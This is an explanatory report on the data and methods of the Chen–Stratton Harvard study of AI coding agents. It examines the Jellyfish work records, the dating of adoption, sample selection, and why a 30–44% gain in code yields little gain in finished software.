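# Data and methods of the Chen–Stratton Harvard study of AI coding agents

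## What the study asks, and how software gets from code to customer

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, ask whether a firm whose engineers use AI to write more code also finishes more software. Fiona Chen and James Stratton are doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard University. They use work records from several hundred companies, obtained through Jellyfish, a firm whose product shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. They compare companies that adopted AI coding tools early with companies that adopted them later or not at all.

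In the August 4, 2026 version of the paper, firms that adopted AI coding agents, the more autonomous kind of tool, added about 30% more lines of code. The increase in the amount of software they finished was too small to distinguish from zero, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain of more than 12%.

A November 14 revision of the study has larger estimates. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports 44% more lines of code and a borderline 13.7% gain in the main measure of finished software. Code still grew much faster than finished work, but the 13.7% figure is above the ceiling that Chen and Stratton gave in August, so figures from this study are hard to interpret without knowing which version they come from.

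### One feature, from request to customer

Suppose a company sells invoicing software and its customers want a button that exports an invoice as a PDF. A product manager enters the request in Jira, a widely used task-tracking system, as an issue, which is a recorded unit of work such as a bug or a small feature. If the button is part of a larger effort, such as a rebuild of all the billing pages, the manager files the issue under an epic, a group of issues that make up a whole project or feature.

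An engineer picks up the issue and writes code on a separate copy of the company's codebase. At each stopping point, the engineer saves a set of changes, called a commit. One commit adds the button, another adds the code that produces the file, and a third adds an automatic test. The engineer then bundles the three into a pull request, which is submitted for others to review before the changes join the main codebase. Many companies do all this on GitHub, a service that stores code and its history.

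The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the pull request, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back. In this example, the reviewer notices that the export fails for invoices in foreign currencies, the engineer adds a fourth commit to fix that, and the reviewer approves. The engineer then merges the change into the main codebase, and the company deploys it to the systems that customers use. Chen and Stratton describe a Jira issue as resolved once its work has been deployed. The epic stays open until the rest of the billing rebuild is done.

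Work on the button has produced perhaps 150 lines of code, four commits, one pull request and one resolved issue. Chen and Stratton use lines added, commits and pull requests to measure code written, and resolved issues and epics to measure finished software.

Measures of code can easily rise without a matching rise in finished features. With an AI tool, the same button might have arrived as 300 lines in eight commits and two pull requests, with more tests and error handling than a person would have written. Every measure of code would have doubled, but the company would still have only one button. Something similar happens on a smaller scale. Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, writes that pull requests made with AI help contain 18% more code on average, according to the company's earlier research. The extra code may be useful, since better tests can prevent trouble later,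 but it does not add to the count of finished features. Some extra code has no value to the firm, for example because it contains errors or the firm never deploys it.

Code can grow faster than finished software even when every extra line is useful, because the later steps have limited capacity. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time to approve 22. If agents raise the number written by 23%, the August estimate for pull requests, the team writes 24.6 a week. Reviewers can approve only 22 of them, so finished work rises by 10% and the queue grows by 2.6 pull requests a week. The pass-through is the share of the gain in code that appears as a gain in finished software. Here it is 10/23, or about 43%. It would be zero if the reviewers had time for only 20 pull requests, and 100% if they had time for 30.

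So the same tool can do a lot for one firm and almost nothing for another, depending on how much spare capacity each has in the steps that AI has not sped up. Economists call the step that sets the pace a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton place their study in a line of research that goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 work on production whose steps depend on one another. Bottlenecks are also why they want data on whole firms. Earlier experiments had already found that AI speeds up particular tasks, but those results don't show what happens in the later steps.

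Chen and Stratton concluded in August that code review is the bottleneck for agents. Arcolano's post for Jellyfish suggests that the bottleneck could also be requirements gathering, design decisions, testing, deployment or coordination between teams. It adds that firms may be giving AI their low-risk chores first. Arcolano knows the industry, but the post does not test these suggestions against each other.

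### Assistants and agents

The study separates two kinds of tool. An AI coding assistant answers questions in a chat window or suggests code as a person writes it. An engineer building the export button with an assistant types the start of a function, accepts or rejects the suggested remainder, and moves on to the next function, so a person looks at each piece of code as it is added.

An AI coding agent carries out a longer programming task semi-autonomously and changes files itself. The engineer might give it the text of the Jira issue and come back later to a finished set of changes, with the tests already run. The engineer then spends less of their effort writing code and more of it checking. If they check carelessly, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code closely. This is a reason to expect agents to strain review more than assistants do, and to estimate their effects separately.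 In August the gains in code were much smaller for assistants than for agents, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

Product names are a rough guide to whether a tool is interactive or agentic. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier post on the Jellyfish site, Chen and Stratton classed GitHub Copilot and Cursor as interactive and Codex and Devin as agentic. They limited their conclusions to the interactive tools and warned that agents "may have vastly different impacts". The usage records in the August paper cover Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Copilot and Cursor have both gained agent features since their release, so a company's licence for one of them does not by itself show which kind of tool its engineers used in a given month.

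### Who did the study, and on what terms

Chen studied mathematics and economics at MIT before Harvard, and Stratton studied economics at the University of Sydney. The August version is Chen's job market paper, the research that an economics doctoral candidate presents to prospective employers. Chen and Stratton thank Erik Brynjolfsson, who has written widely on AI and productivity, and the Harvard economists Raj Chetty and Larry Katz, among others, for guidance.

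Three programmes funded the research: the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, the Schmidt Sciences AI at Work Program, and the Stone Program in Wealth Distribution, Inequality, and Social Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. The biography accompanying Chen's *Shaping the Future of Work* also lists an affiliation with the Stone Program. None of the funders makes AI coding tools.

Jellyfish, which has a commercial interest in the subject, supplied the data, and Chen and Stratton thank four of its staff for their expertise in AI and software engineering. The research agreement required them to show Jellyfish the manuscript only so that the company could check it for proprietary information, and Jellyfish did not review the scientific content. The results are based on aggregated and anonymized data, and Chen and Stratton state that the conclusions are their own, not the company's.

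It is not obvious which result Jellyfish would have preferred, because it sells companies a way to measure what they get from AI and could benefit from either a large effect or a small one. In a press release of March 17, 2026, Jellyfish (2026) called the productivity gains from AI tools "real" and summed up the Harvard research in one line, saying that coding gets faster and code quality does not seem to suffer. It did not mention the lack of a gain in finished features. Arcolano's post was mostly about that finding, and then advised engineering leaders to map their delivery pipeline and find where work gets stuck, which is a job for software like Jellyfish's.

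The dependence on Jellyfish matters more for the sample and for replication. The data cover only the company's customers, and the earlier analysis drew on 500 of them that had opted into research. Because the records are proprietary, other economists cannot rerun the estimates unless Jellyfish gives them access.

### Three versions of the paper

Chen and Stratton have revised the paper twice since first releasing it in January 2026. In the table, the January figures, for the preliminary version, come from Jellyfish, and the November figures come from Woodruff.

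| Version | Firms | Workers | Period covered | Tools studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 7, 2026 | about 500 | about 100,000 | | |
| August 4, 2026 | 718 | about 700,000 | January 2021 to March 2026 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code |
| November 14, 2026 | 655 | 720,542 | January 2021 to August 2026 | |

The count in the workers column grew sevenfold between January and August while the number of firms grew by less than half, so the average firm went from 200 people to almost 1,000. Companies did not grow that much in seven months. Jellyfish's March 2026 benchmark covered more than 700 companies and 200,000 engineers, fewer than 300 per company. Most likely, the later versions count people more broadly, perhaps including everyone who appears in the records at any time in more than five years, and perhaps some people who are not engineers. The August text uses "workers"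 where Jellyfish's announcements use "software engineers".

The number of firms is a better measure of how much evidence there is, because the study dates AI adoption firm by firm. That number fell between the August and November versions. At least 63 firms left the sample, and the November version also added five months of data. The two sets of estimates may differ partly because the tools were better and more firms had them in the new months, and partly because the sample includes different firms.

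### The October headlines

The paper reached the technology press in October 2026, two months after the August version and a month before the next one. On October 12, TechRadar published *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026). The rest of the headline described a "human bottleneck" that "slows everything down". A day later, the German site WinFuture published *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026) ("Programming AI produces more code, but not more software").

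Both headlines overstate the August results. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, but the estimates for finished work were slightly positive, so "everything" did not slow down. "Not more software" is too strong, because the estimate was uncertain and the data were still compatible with a gain of up to 12%. WinFuture's opening summary is closer to the paper in reporting that software output did not rise as much as code output. It also reports that developers saved no time in the end, but a flat count of finished work cannot establish that, since a team could finish the same number of tasks in fewer hours.

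Neither headline could reflect the November estimates, and the data behind both end in March 2026, before the release of several coding models that firms were using by the autumn.

"Software" in such reports, like "features shipped" in Arcolano's post, is also shorthand. Chen and Stratton count resolved Jira issues and resolved epics, not releases, which are the new versions of a product that a company makes available to customers. One release can contain a single urgent fix or the work of forty issues, and a company that releases every day may finish no more than one that releases every month. Counting resolved issues avoids that problem, but each company decides how much work goes into one issue, so the export button could have been one issue at one company and three at another.

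## Assembling the records: what the Jellyfish data contain and leave out

Jellyfish gathers data on its customers' engineering work from five kinds of system: Jira, version control (GitHub and similar services), personnel records, calendars, and the AI coding tools themselves. Customers give Jellyfish permission to read their existing accounts, so nobody has to fill in a timesheet. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, lists GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Jira and dozens of other services that connect this way.

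The Jellyfish records are useful for research mainly because they don't rely on people's memories or estimates. An engineer who answers a survey about the time AI saves may guess badly, whereas a commit has an exact time and size. But companies keep these records to run their business, so they omit work done outside the connected tools, such as a design settled over lunch.

### What each source shows

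The personnel records, which according to Sacra include payroll data, show who works at a firm and when. Without them, researchers could not tell whether an engineer who made no commits in August was on holiday or had left.

Version control is the richest source on coding. GitHub stores the author, time and size of every commit. For a pull request it also stores the time of submission, the reviewers' comments and the approval, so Chen and Stratton can measure how much code people wrote and how long others took to review it. But a commit looks the same whether the engineer typed the lines or pasted them from a chat window. Some teams also combine all the commits in a pull request into one before merging it, and others don't, so commit counts are a poor way to compare two firms. Comparing one firm with itself over time is safer, as long as its teams' habits stay the same.

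Jira shows which issues each engineer was working on and how far they got. Each issue also has a written description, and in their earlier post Chen and Stratton used the text of about 17 million issues to classify engineers' work. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, label 1% of each company's issues with one of twelve categories, such as bug, documentation or security. They then trained a small neural network to apply the same labels to the rest. Before the adoption of interactive AI tools, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were of kinds that mainly involve coding and need little knowledge of the company. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. The method's main weakness is that any systematic mistake by GPT-4o-mini would carry over to the other 99% of issues.

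Calendars give only a rough idea of how engineers divide their time, because they show meetings but not what engineers do between them. Chen and Stratton can date each firm's adoption from the AI-usage records, which cover only Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

### From events to one row per worker per month

Together these sources produce a list of dated events, in which the same person may appear under a GitHub username, a Jira account and a payroll entry. The next step after matching these records is to add up each person's events by calendar month, which gives one row per worker per month. The regressions in the earlier post use this layout.

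Take the button that exports an invoice as a PDF. Suppose the engineer submits the pull request on March 30, the reviewer sends it back, and the fix, the approval and the deployment all happen on April 2. Suppose also that the company adopts a coding agent on April 1. The engineer's rows would look like this:

| Month | Lines added | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Issues resolved | Firm has adopted an agent |
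| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 130 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| April | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

An issue finished just after adoption counts as post-adoption work, even if the engineer wrote nearly all the code before adoption. Every firm has some work in progress on its adoption date, so the first month or so after adoption is a poor guide to the tool's effect.

Monthly rows make hundreds of millions of events manageable and make it possible to compare each worker with the same worker in earlier months. But they lose the order and timing of events within a month. Three commits in March could have come in one afternoon or ten days apart. Anything that depends on exact times, such as how long a pull request waited for a reviewer, has to be calculated from the original events.

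A newer difficulty is that some pull requests now come entirely from AI agents. In March 2026, Jellyfish described this activity as low overall but growing exponentially. Such a pull request could be credited to the engineer who started the agent, to the agent's own account, or to nobody. If it is credited to nobody, the study would miss part of the gain in code. If the agent has its own row, the firm appears to have gained a worker. One check would be to compare the sum of the pull requests in the workers' rows with the firm's total.

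The published results are based on aggregated, anonymized data. Anonymity protects the engineers, whose employers opted into research, but it also prevents outside checks. If one firm's code output doubled in a month, readers could not check whether it had just bought a competitor. Aggregation hides the variation around an average. A 30% gain in code could mean that every engineer wrote 30% more, or that three in ten wrote twice as much and the rest wrote the same amount as before. In the second case, the extra review work might fall on a few teams.

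### How much data there is

The August paper gives round totals of 700,000 workers and 300 million events. Secondary reports on that version have a more exact count of 725,938 workers and a breakdown of the events:

| Type of record | August count | Average per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | 200.9 million | 277 |
| Jira issues | 68.3 million | 94 |
| Pull requests | 49.1 million | 68 |
| Calendar events | 21.3 million | 29 |

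These add up to about 340 million, so the paper's total is either heavily rounded down or leaves something out. There are about four commits to a pull request, as in the export-button example. The calendar figure of 29 is strangely low, since someone with one meeting a week would reach it in about seven months and the data span 63 months. A meeting may count once however many people attend, but even then the calendars probably cover only some of the firms or staff. Any result about meetings therefore rests on less evidence than a result about code.

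The study's 725,938 workers probably include product managers, designers and others who use the connected tools, as well as engineers. Jellyfish's benchmark includes 200,000 engineers but covers only 13 weeks, from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* Staff turnover over the longer study period is unlikely to explain the difference alone. If the benchmark companies had employed 200,000 engineers throughout that period, they would have needed to replace about half of them every year to reach the study's total.

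This can distort any average per worker. If a firm connects its design department to Jellyfish shortly after adopting an agent, its average number of commits per worker falls even though nobody is coding less. In the earlier post, Chen and Stratton controlled for this by comparing each worker with their own usual level.

For the November version, Woodruff gives a total of 445 million events. The five extra months cannot explain the increase from the August version. At that version's average rate, they would add fewer than 30 million events, and the sample had lost firms in the meantime. The November total probably includes kinds of events that the August total left out, or more of the firms' past records. Either way, the higher total is not evidence that engineers were doing 50% more work.

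### Counting employees with LinkedIn

Jellyfish can count only people who are active in the connected tools, so its headcounts are an unreliable measure of whether AI reduces employment. When a company connects another department, the count rises even if the company has hired no one, and sales and support staff may never appear. Chen and Stratton therefore also use LinkedIn work histories from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles and turns them into headcounts. According to WRDS's *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue entry from a data service for academics, coverage is global and starts in 2007, with monthly updates. The data therefore span the whole study period at the same frequency as the Jellyfish rows.

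The LinkedIn measure is the number of people who list a firm as their employer. In the August version, neither this number nor the Jellyfish count of active engineers changed significantly after firms adopted agents. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the data are compatible with the loss of one engineering job in eight.

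The more precise figure doesn't establish whether the number of engineers changed, because engineers are only part of the workforce. At a firm where one employee in five is an engineer, cutting a tenth of the engineers would lower total employment by 2%, which is within the margin of error.

Linking the two sets of records also requires deciding what counts as one firm. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* gives the example of Bank of America and BofA, two names for the same employer, and of Sprint, which it treats as a subsidiary of SoftBank. Revelio maps the different names to a common company identifier. This could cause a problem if a Jellyfish customer is, say, a 300-person software unit inside a group of 20,000, because a headcount for the whole group would hide any change in the unit. Such cases should be easy to spot, since the LinkedIn total would be many times the number of workers on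 Jellyfish.

Revelio Labs' *Company Overview* names inconsistent job titles and unrepresentative coverage as the two main problems with public employment records. A total headcount doesn't need job titles, but coverage is still a problem because some people have no profile. Profiles can also be out of date. Someone who loses a job may leave it on their profile for months, so data ending in March 2026 could miss some layoffs from early that year.

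### Which firms are in the sample

A firm enters the data by buying engineering analytics, connecting its tools and agreeing to let its data be used for research. A five-person start-up has little reason to buy analytics, since its founder can see what everyone is working on. The customers Jellyfish named in March 2026 include the betting company DraftKings, the property company Keller Williams and the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. This seems right, but nobody has measured it for this sample.

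This kind of selection limits how far the results apply to firms that don't use Jellyfish. The gain in code may be larger than at a typical firm, because managers who track AI use are likely to encourage it. Software quality probably holds up better too, because a disciplined firm is less likely to let reviewers approve code without checking it carefully. The selection does not by itself invalidate the comparison within the study, because the firms that adopted late or never are also Jellyfish customers.

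It is much harder to tell which way the sample skews the result for finished software. A firm with strict review could have a worse bottleneck than a careless one, which would make the August result too pessimistic for firms in general. But a well-run firm should also be quicker to notice the queue and move people to clear it, in which case the typical firm would do worse than the sample. The study is a poor guide to small start-ups where one person writes, checks and deploys the code, because they are so different from the firms in the sample.

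Some kinds of selection could distort the estimates. If firms that were pleased with their AI tools were more willing to share data, the sample would contain too many successes. And if a firm bought Jellyfish in 2025 and supplied its code history back to 2021, it is in the sample only because it survived until 2025, and competitors that failed before then are missing. Chen and Stratton could partly check for such selection by using the Revelio data to compare the size and growth of the sampled firms with those of other software employers.

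The fall from 718 firms in August to 655 in November raises a similar worry. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of a German programme on software architecture, gives the same November counts as Woodruff, but neither source explains the fall. Some customers may have left Jellyfish or withdrawn from the research, or Chen and Stratton may have tightened the inclusion rules, for example by dropping firms with gaps in their records.

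A stricter rule for including firms would probably improve the data. Departures would be more worrying if they were related to AI, for instance if firms cancelled their analytics after seeing poor returns from their coding agents. The number of workers fell by less than 1%, compared with 9% for firms, but this offers little reassurance because the missing firms may have been small, or new workers at the remaining firms may have replaced those lost. The most useful check would be to repeat the August analysis, which ends in March 2026, using only the firms still in the sample. If the estimates barely changed, the larger effects in November would have to come from the newer months or from a change in method.

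### What the records lack

The five sources Chen and Stratton list do not include records of releases, although Jellyfish can track deployments for at least some customers. TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, reported that its deployment rate, as measured in Jellyfish, doubled after it adopted the AI tool Augment Code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) could count releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

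The sources do not include revenue either. If a firm still finishes 50 issues a month but picks ones that customers will pay more for, it has gained from AI, and the study would record no change. The study could also record an increase when a firm has gained little, if agents make it easy to clear minor requests that nobody much wanted.

The Jellyfish data contain no records of outages, as Woodruff points out. The nearest substitute is the number of bug reports in Jira, but one report can be about a misaligned label or a day when no customer could log in. Chen and Stratton did hear about outages in their interviews (Woodruff counts 21 interviews). One engineer described failures caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company began to require senior approval for all AI-generated code. A single account can't show how common such failures are. If they are common, the count of finished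 issues overstates what firms gained, because some of that work later broke.

The last gap is AI use outside the three tracked tools. An engineer may paste code into a chatbot on a personal account, or a whole firm may use another tool, such as Augment Code. Augment Code is not one of the three, although Jellyfish announced in March 2026 that it could collect usage data from it for customers of both companies. Such a firm can be counted as a non-adopter while its engineers use AI every day, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Suppose agents raise the amount of code by 40%, and a quarter of the supposed non-adopters take up untracked agents in the same months as the adopters. Code in the comparison group then rises by 10%, and the measured difference falls from 40 to 30 percentage points.

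## Dating when a firm adopted an AI tool

Chen and Stratton compare each firm's work before and after it adopted AI, so they need an adoption date for every firm that did. Most firms adopt a tool in stages. A few engineers try it, security and legal staff check it, one team pilots it, and eventually the company pays for everyone to use it. The researchers have to choose one of these events as the adoption date, and the choice affects the size of the estimates.

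### The licence rule

In their undated post on the Jellyfish site, Chen and Stratton count a firm as adopting AI on the date it begins using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They observe this through Jellyfish's connections to the tools' APIs, which let one program request data from another. In the regressions, adoption is an on/off variable that takes the same value for every worker at the firm.

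Buying a business licence is a company decision that leaves a dated record. In the August version, Chen and Stratton point out that firms gather information, get security and legal approval, and run small pilots before buying such a tool. They argue that the length of this process varies between firms for reasons that plausibly have nothing to do with how fast the firms are growing. The comparison of early with late adopters relies on this variation. For example, a firm whose lawyers take five months gets a later adoption date than one whose lawyers take one month, even if the engineers at both are equally keen.

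The rule works poorly for pilots. If ten engineers out of 300 test Copilot on a business licence, the rule dates adoption to the start of the test, and the next few months count as post-adoption even though almost nobody has the tool. If the ten use free trials instead, the rule dates adoption to the company-wide purchase, and the test falls in the "before" period. Chen and Stratton don't say in the post how they treat a firm that runs a pilot and then cancels.

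### What counts as adopting an agent

The rule in the post covers only interactive tools. The August version also covers agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so a firm may need two adoption dates. The August introduction's description of the research design mentions differences in when firms adopted each kind of tool, but doesn't specify what event marks the adoption of an agent. Woodruff is equally general about the November data, saying that they include records of which firms adopted which AI coding tools.

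At least three rules would fit these descriptions, and they can give quite different dates. For example, a hypothetical firm licenses Copilot in March 2023. GitHub adds agent features to Copilot in, say, April 2025, the firm's engineers start using them in June, and the firm licenses Claude Code in January 2026.

| Possible rule for agents | Date at the invented firm | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
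| The firm begins using a Claude Code licence | January 2026 | Work done with agents in Copilot or Cursor counts as work without agents |
| Someone first uses agent features in any tracked tool | June 2025 | One engineer's experiment can set the date for the whole firm |
| A product the firm already licenses gains agent features | April 2025 | All existing customers of a product get the same date, whether or not they use the features |

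Dating adoption from the Claude Code licence would be the simplest extension of the earlier rule. Using the product's upgrade date seems least likely, because it would remove most of the variation between firms that the study needs.

If the Claude Code licence sets the date, the invented firm has seven months of agent use in its "before" period, which makes the agents' effect look too small. The effect of assistants, by contrast, could look too large. A firm that licensed Cursor in autumn 2025 would count as adopting an assistant even if its engineers mostly used Cursor's agent. Some of the statistically insignificant 12% gain in lines of code that the August version attributes to assistants could then be due to agents. This could be checked by estimating the effect of assistants using only the months before Copilot and Cursor had agent features. If the estimate fell noticeably below 12%,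 the two categories have probably been mixed.

Copilot is several years older than Claude Code, so many firms that adopted an agent probably had an assistant already. For them, the estimated 30% gain in lines of code from the agent would come on top of whatever the assistant had added. With the August point estimates, a firm that adopted an assistant and then an agent would write 1.12 × 1.30 = 1.46 times as much code as it did without AI.

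Jellyfish uses "agent" more narrowly. According to ZenML's summary of Jellyfish research, *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025), the company counts Devin and Codex as autonomous agents but groups Claude Code with Copilot and Cursor as coding tools. Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* reports that in the last three months of 2025, fewer than half of companies used a fully autonomous agent, and such agents were involved in less than 0.2% of pull requests. That share is too small to explain the 23% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton estimated for agents in August, so the agents behind that result are almost certainly ones that engineers run at their own computers and supervise as they work.

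The mix may have changed since then. Jellyfish reports, on a page with data up to July 2026, that agents now open nearly half of the pull requests at the top AI adopters. The November version covers those months, so the tools it counts as "agents" may include many more that work unattended.

### When real use began before the recorded date

Engineers can pay for an AI tool themselves and use it at work for months before their employer buys a licence. The employer's API connection won't show this use, and the code they write in those months looks unaided. When the firm buys licences, some engineers only switch accounts, so the records show an adoption even though they work the same way as before.

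Personal accounts are common enough that *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyses their users separately from those on organizational accounts. But people also use personal accounts for hobby projects, so counting them wouldn't show how much company code people produced with them.

A late data connection causes the same error. Suppose a firm licensed Copilot in 2023 and became a Jellyfish customer in 2025. Its code history goes back years, but if Copilot's API returns only recent usage, the firm's first AI record will be from 2025, two years after it adopted the tool.

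This kind of error should be fairly easy to spot. After a firm buys a tool, the number of users normally starts low and grows over several months. A firm with 120 of its 200 engineers active in the first recorded month was almost certainly using the tool before then. Chen and Stratton could drop such firms, or ask Jellyfish for the date of each connection and check how often it matches the adoption date.

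A firm's recorded date can also be too late if it first used an agent other than the three tracked tools. For example, if a firm starts using Codex in September 2025 and licenses Claude Code in January 2026, its recorded date is four months late. This was probably a minor problem for the August version, because few pull requests involved Codex or Devin in late 2025. It is a bigger problem for the November version, because the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues. However, the fastest growth was outside software development, so use by engineers must have grown more slowly.

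Recording a firm's adoption date too late can make an AI agent's measured effect too small, even if every line count is correct. Suppose a firm writes 100,000 lines of code a month and an agent raises this to 130,000, a true effect of 30%, while output at the comparison firms doesn't change. The baseline is the average of the six months before the recorded adoption date, but the engineers started using the agent three months before that date. The baseline therefore contains three months at 100,000 lines and three at 130,000, which average 115,000. The measured effect is 130,000/115,000, a gain of about 13%, which is less than half the true effect.

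| Months by which the recorded date is late | Baseline (lines a month) | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 105,000 | 24% |
| 2 | 110,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 115,000 | 13% |
| 6 | 130,000 | 0% |

If the adoption dates were three months late for a third of the firms and correct for the rest, the average measured effect would be about 24%.

A longer baseline reduces the effect of a dating error. With 24 months instead of six, the same three-month error would raise the baseline by less than 4%, and the measured effect would be 25%. The study's data start in January 2021, so long baselines are possible for firms with a full history. In a month-by-month plot, a rise in output shortly before the recorded date would suggest that the date is too late. It isn't conclusive, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI tools, which is also a problem for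 the comparison between adopters and other firms.

A date can also be too early, for example when it comes from a small pilot. If the engineers in the example started three months after the recorded date, the first six "after" months would average 115,000 lines against a correct baseline of 100,000, so the measured effect would be 15%. This error shrinks as more months of data are added.

Late adoption dates shrink the measured gains in code written and software finished by similar proportions, so they would not by themselves produce a large gap between the two. Suppose the agent also raises finished work by 10%, so that the true pass-through is a third. With the three-month error, the measured gain in finished work is just under 5% (1.10/1.05), and the measured pass-through is about 37%. But a 5% gain is much harder to distinguish from zero than a 10% gain, so poor dating could help explain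 why the August version found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

### Treating the whole firm as one adopter

Under the licence rule, every engineer at a firm counts as adopting on the same day, including those who never open the tool. One reason to accept this is that engineers choose whether to use AI, and their choices may be related to their work. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that engineers at Microsoft first tried command-line agents mainly through their social networks, and that whether they kept using them was linked more to their coding activity than to demographics. Users and non-users at the same company may therefore have differed before either had an agent.

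An engineer's use of an agent can also change the work of colleagues who don't use one. Suppose half of a firm's engineers use an agent and write 60% more code, while the other half spend more time reviewing that code and write 10% less. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 78% (1.60/0.90), but the firm as a whole writes only 25% more. The 25% is the right number for a study of whether firms produce more software. Finished work is also hard to assign to one person, since a resolved issue may have needed an author, a reviewer and a tester.

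Dating adoption by firm dilutes the measured effect of the tool, because the firm's average includes engineers who don't use it. If half the engineers use the tool and each writes 60% more code, while the others write as much as before, the firm's average rises by 30%. That is a correct estimate of the effect on the firm, but it is only half the effect on an engineer who uses the tool. Chen and Stratton say dilution is probably why their August estimates for code are at the low end of the literature, which includes studies that date adoption person by person.

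This explanation is plausible, but it depends on how many engineers used agents. The 30% estimate for lines of code implies a gain per user of 60% if half of them did, but only 33% if 90% did, in which case dilution explains very little. Both figures assume that users and non-users wrote equal amounts beforehand. ZenML reports that the median adoption rate among developers in Jellyfish's data rose from 22% to 90% over a period starting in June 2024. That figure covers AI coding tools in general, and use of agents may have been much lower, especially in the first months after a firm bought them.

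The calculation also changes if the users already wrote more code than their colleagues. If they are half the staff but wrote two-thirds of the firm's code before adoption, a 60% gain for them raises the firm's total by 40%.

Dilution and a late adoption date can together make a tool look much less effective than it is. If an agent makes its users write 60% more code and half the engineers use it, the firm's average would rise by 30%. Dating the adoption three months late would then reduce the measured effect to 13%.

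The on/off variable also treats light and heavy use alike, although the amount of use clearly varies widely. In the Jellyfish report *The State of AI*, Pardinas (2026) found that the median user's monthly AI spending at a typical company rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. That May, more than half of all users spent under $100, but the top 1% spent at least $2,452. Spending is a rough measure of use, partly because newer models and features make the same work more expensive.

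An adoption date also doesn't show how heavily a firm used the tool, which could change over time. Pardinas describes a sharp shift in usage in January 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A firm that had held a licence since the summer of 2025 could have seen a second jump in output that winter without a new adoption date. The August version includes only three months from January 2026 onwards, while the November version includes eight, so the larger November estimates could partly reflect much heavier use of the same licences.

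### Other ways to measure adoption

In *From Hype to Impact*, Jellyfish says companies often start by measuring the share of engineers who have an AI licence and the number who use it. As they gain experience with AI, they compare daily with weekly use, and later look at how much of the codebase AI has touched. Nickolas Albarran, a product researcher at Jellyfish, says there is "no magic number".

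Knowing what share of engineers actively use a tool would solve part of the dilution problem. Researchers could date adoption from the month when, say, a quarter of engineers used an agent, or drop the single date and estimate how output changes as the share rises. Either way, small pilots would no longer set the date. The threshold would be arbitrary, so researchers should repeat the analysis at 10% and 50% to see whether the results hold.

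A more serious difficulty is that activity in a coding tool depends partly on how much code engineers are writing. They may have little reason to open Cursor during a month of planning, then open it every day the next month when they write a lot of code. Use and output then rise together even if the tool has no effect. A licence date doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same however busy the engineers are.

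The difference may be large. Jellyfish plotted how often each company's engineers used AI when coding each week against how many pull requests they merged per engineer. Full use was associated with twice as many pull requests as no use. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used data from the same platform and estimated a 23% rise for agents. The two results differ partly because few firms go from no use to full use when they buy a licence. But the plot also compares companies that differ in many other ways, and busy weeks with quiet ones, so the doubling is not a good estimate of AI's effect.

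Counting days of use per engineer gives more detail but has the same difficulty. In Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering*, daily Cursor users merged 10.3 pull requests a month, compared with 7.0 for their peers, and finished 8.0 issues, compared with 6.3. Jellyfish reports these as gains of 33% and 22%, apparently by dividing by the daily users' totals. Relative to the peers, the gains are 47% and 27%. An engineer who codes every day has more chances to use Cursor than a team lead who spends half the week in meetings, and would probably merge more pull requests even without it.

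Version control already holds the evidence needed to date adoption from a firm's first agent-written pull request. This method doesn't require a licence or an API connection, so it can date adoption that happened before the firm joined Jellyfish and can cover tools such as Codex and Devin. Jellyfish counts a pull request as agent-generated if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits.

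But much agent work doesn't meet that definition. When an engineer runs an agent on their own computer and commits the result under their own name, the pull request looks like any other, so the recorded adoption date may be too late. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of public GitHub projects, detects agents from traces in files and commits, and its authors suspect it underestimates adoption. The date may also be too early, because a single trial can produce a first agent-written pull request long before the firm uses agents regularly.

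This would probably be a worse main definition than the licence rule, but it would work better as a check on that rule. If a firm's code contains regular agent commits in the months before its recorded adoption date, the date is too late, and Chen and Stratton could move it earlier or leave the firm out. If the estimates rose after this correction, that would suggest misdating was one reason the original figures were low.

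## Comparing firms that adopted early, late or not at all

Once each adopter has an adoption date, the researchers have to choose which firms to compare it with. The simplest comparison, used in Jellyfish's public benchmark, is between companies that use AI heavily and those that use it lightly. Jellyfish groups companies by the share of their engineers who use AI coding tools at least three days a week. According to Briefly's summary of the benchmark, *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*, engineers at companies in the top group, where that share is at least 75%, merged an average of 2.2 pull requests a week, compared with 1.12 at low-adoption companies. Jellyfish's own trends page for February 2026 puts the ratio at about two to one.

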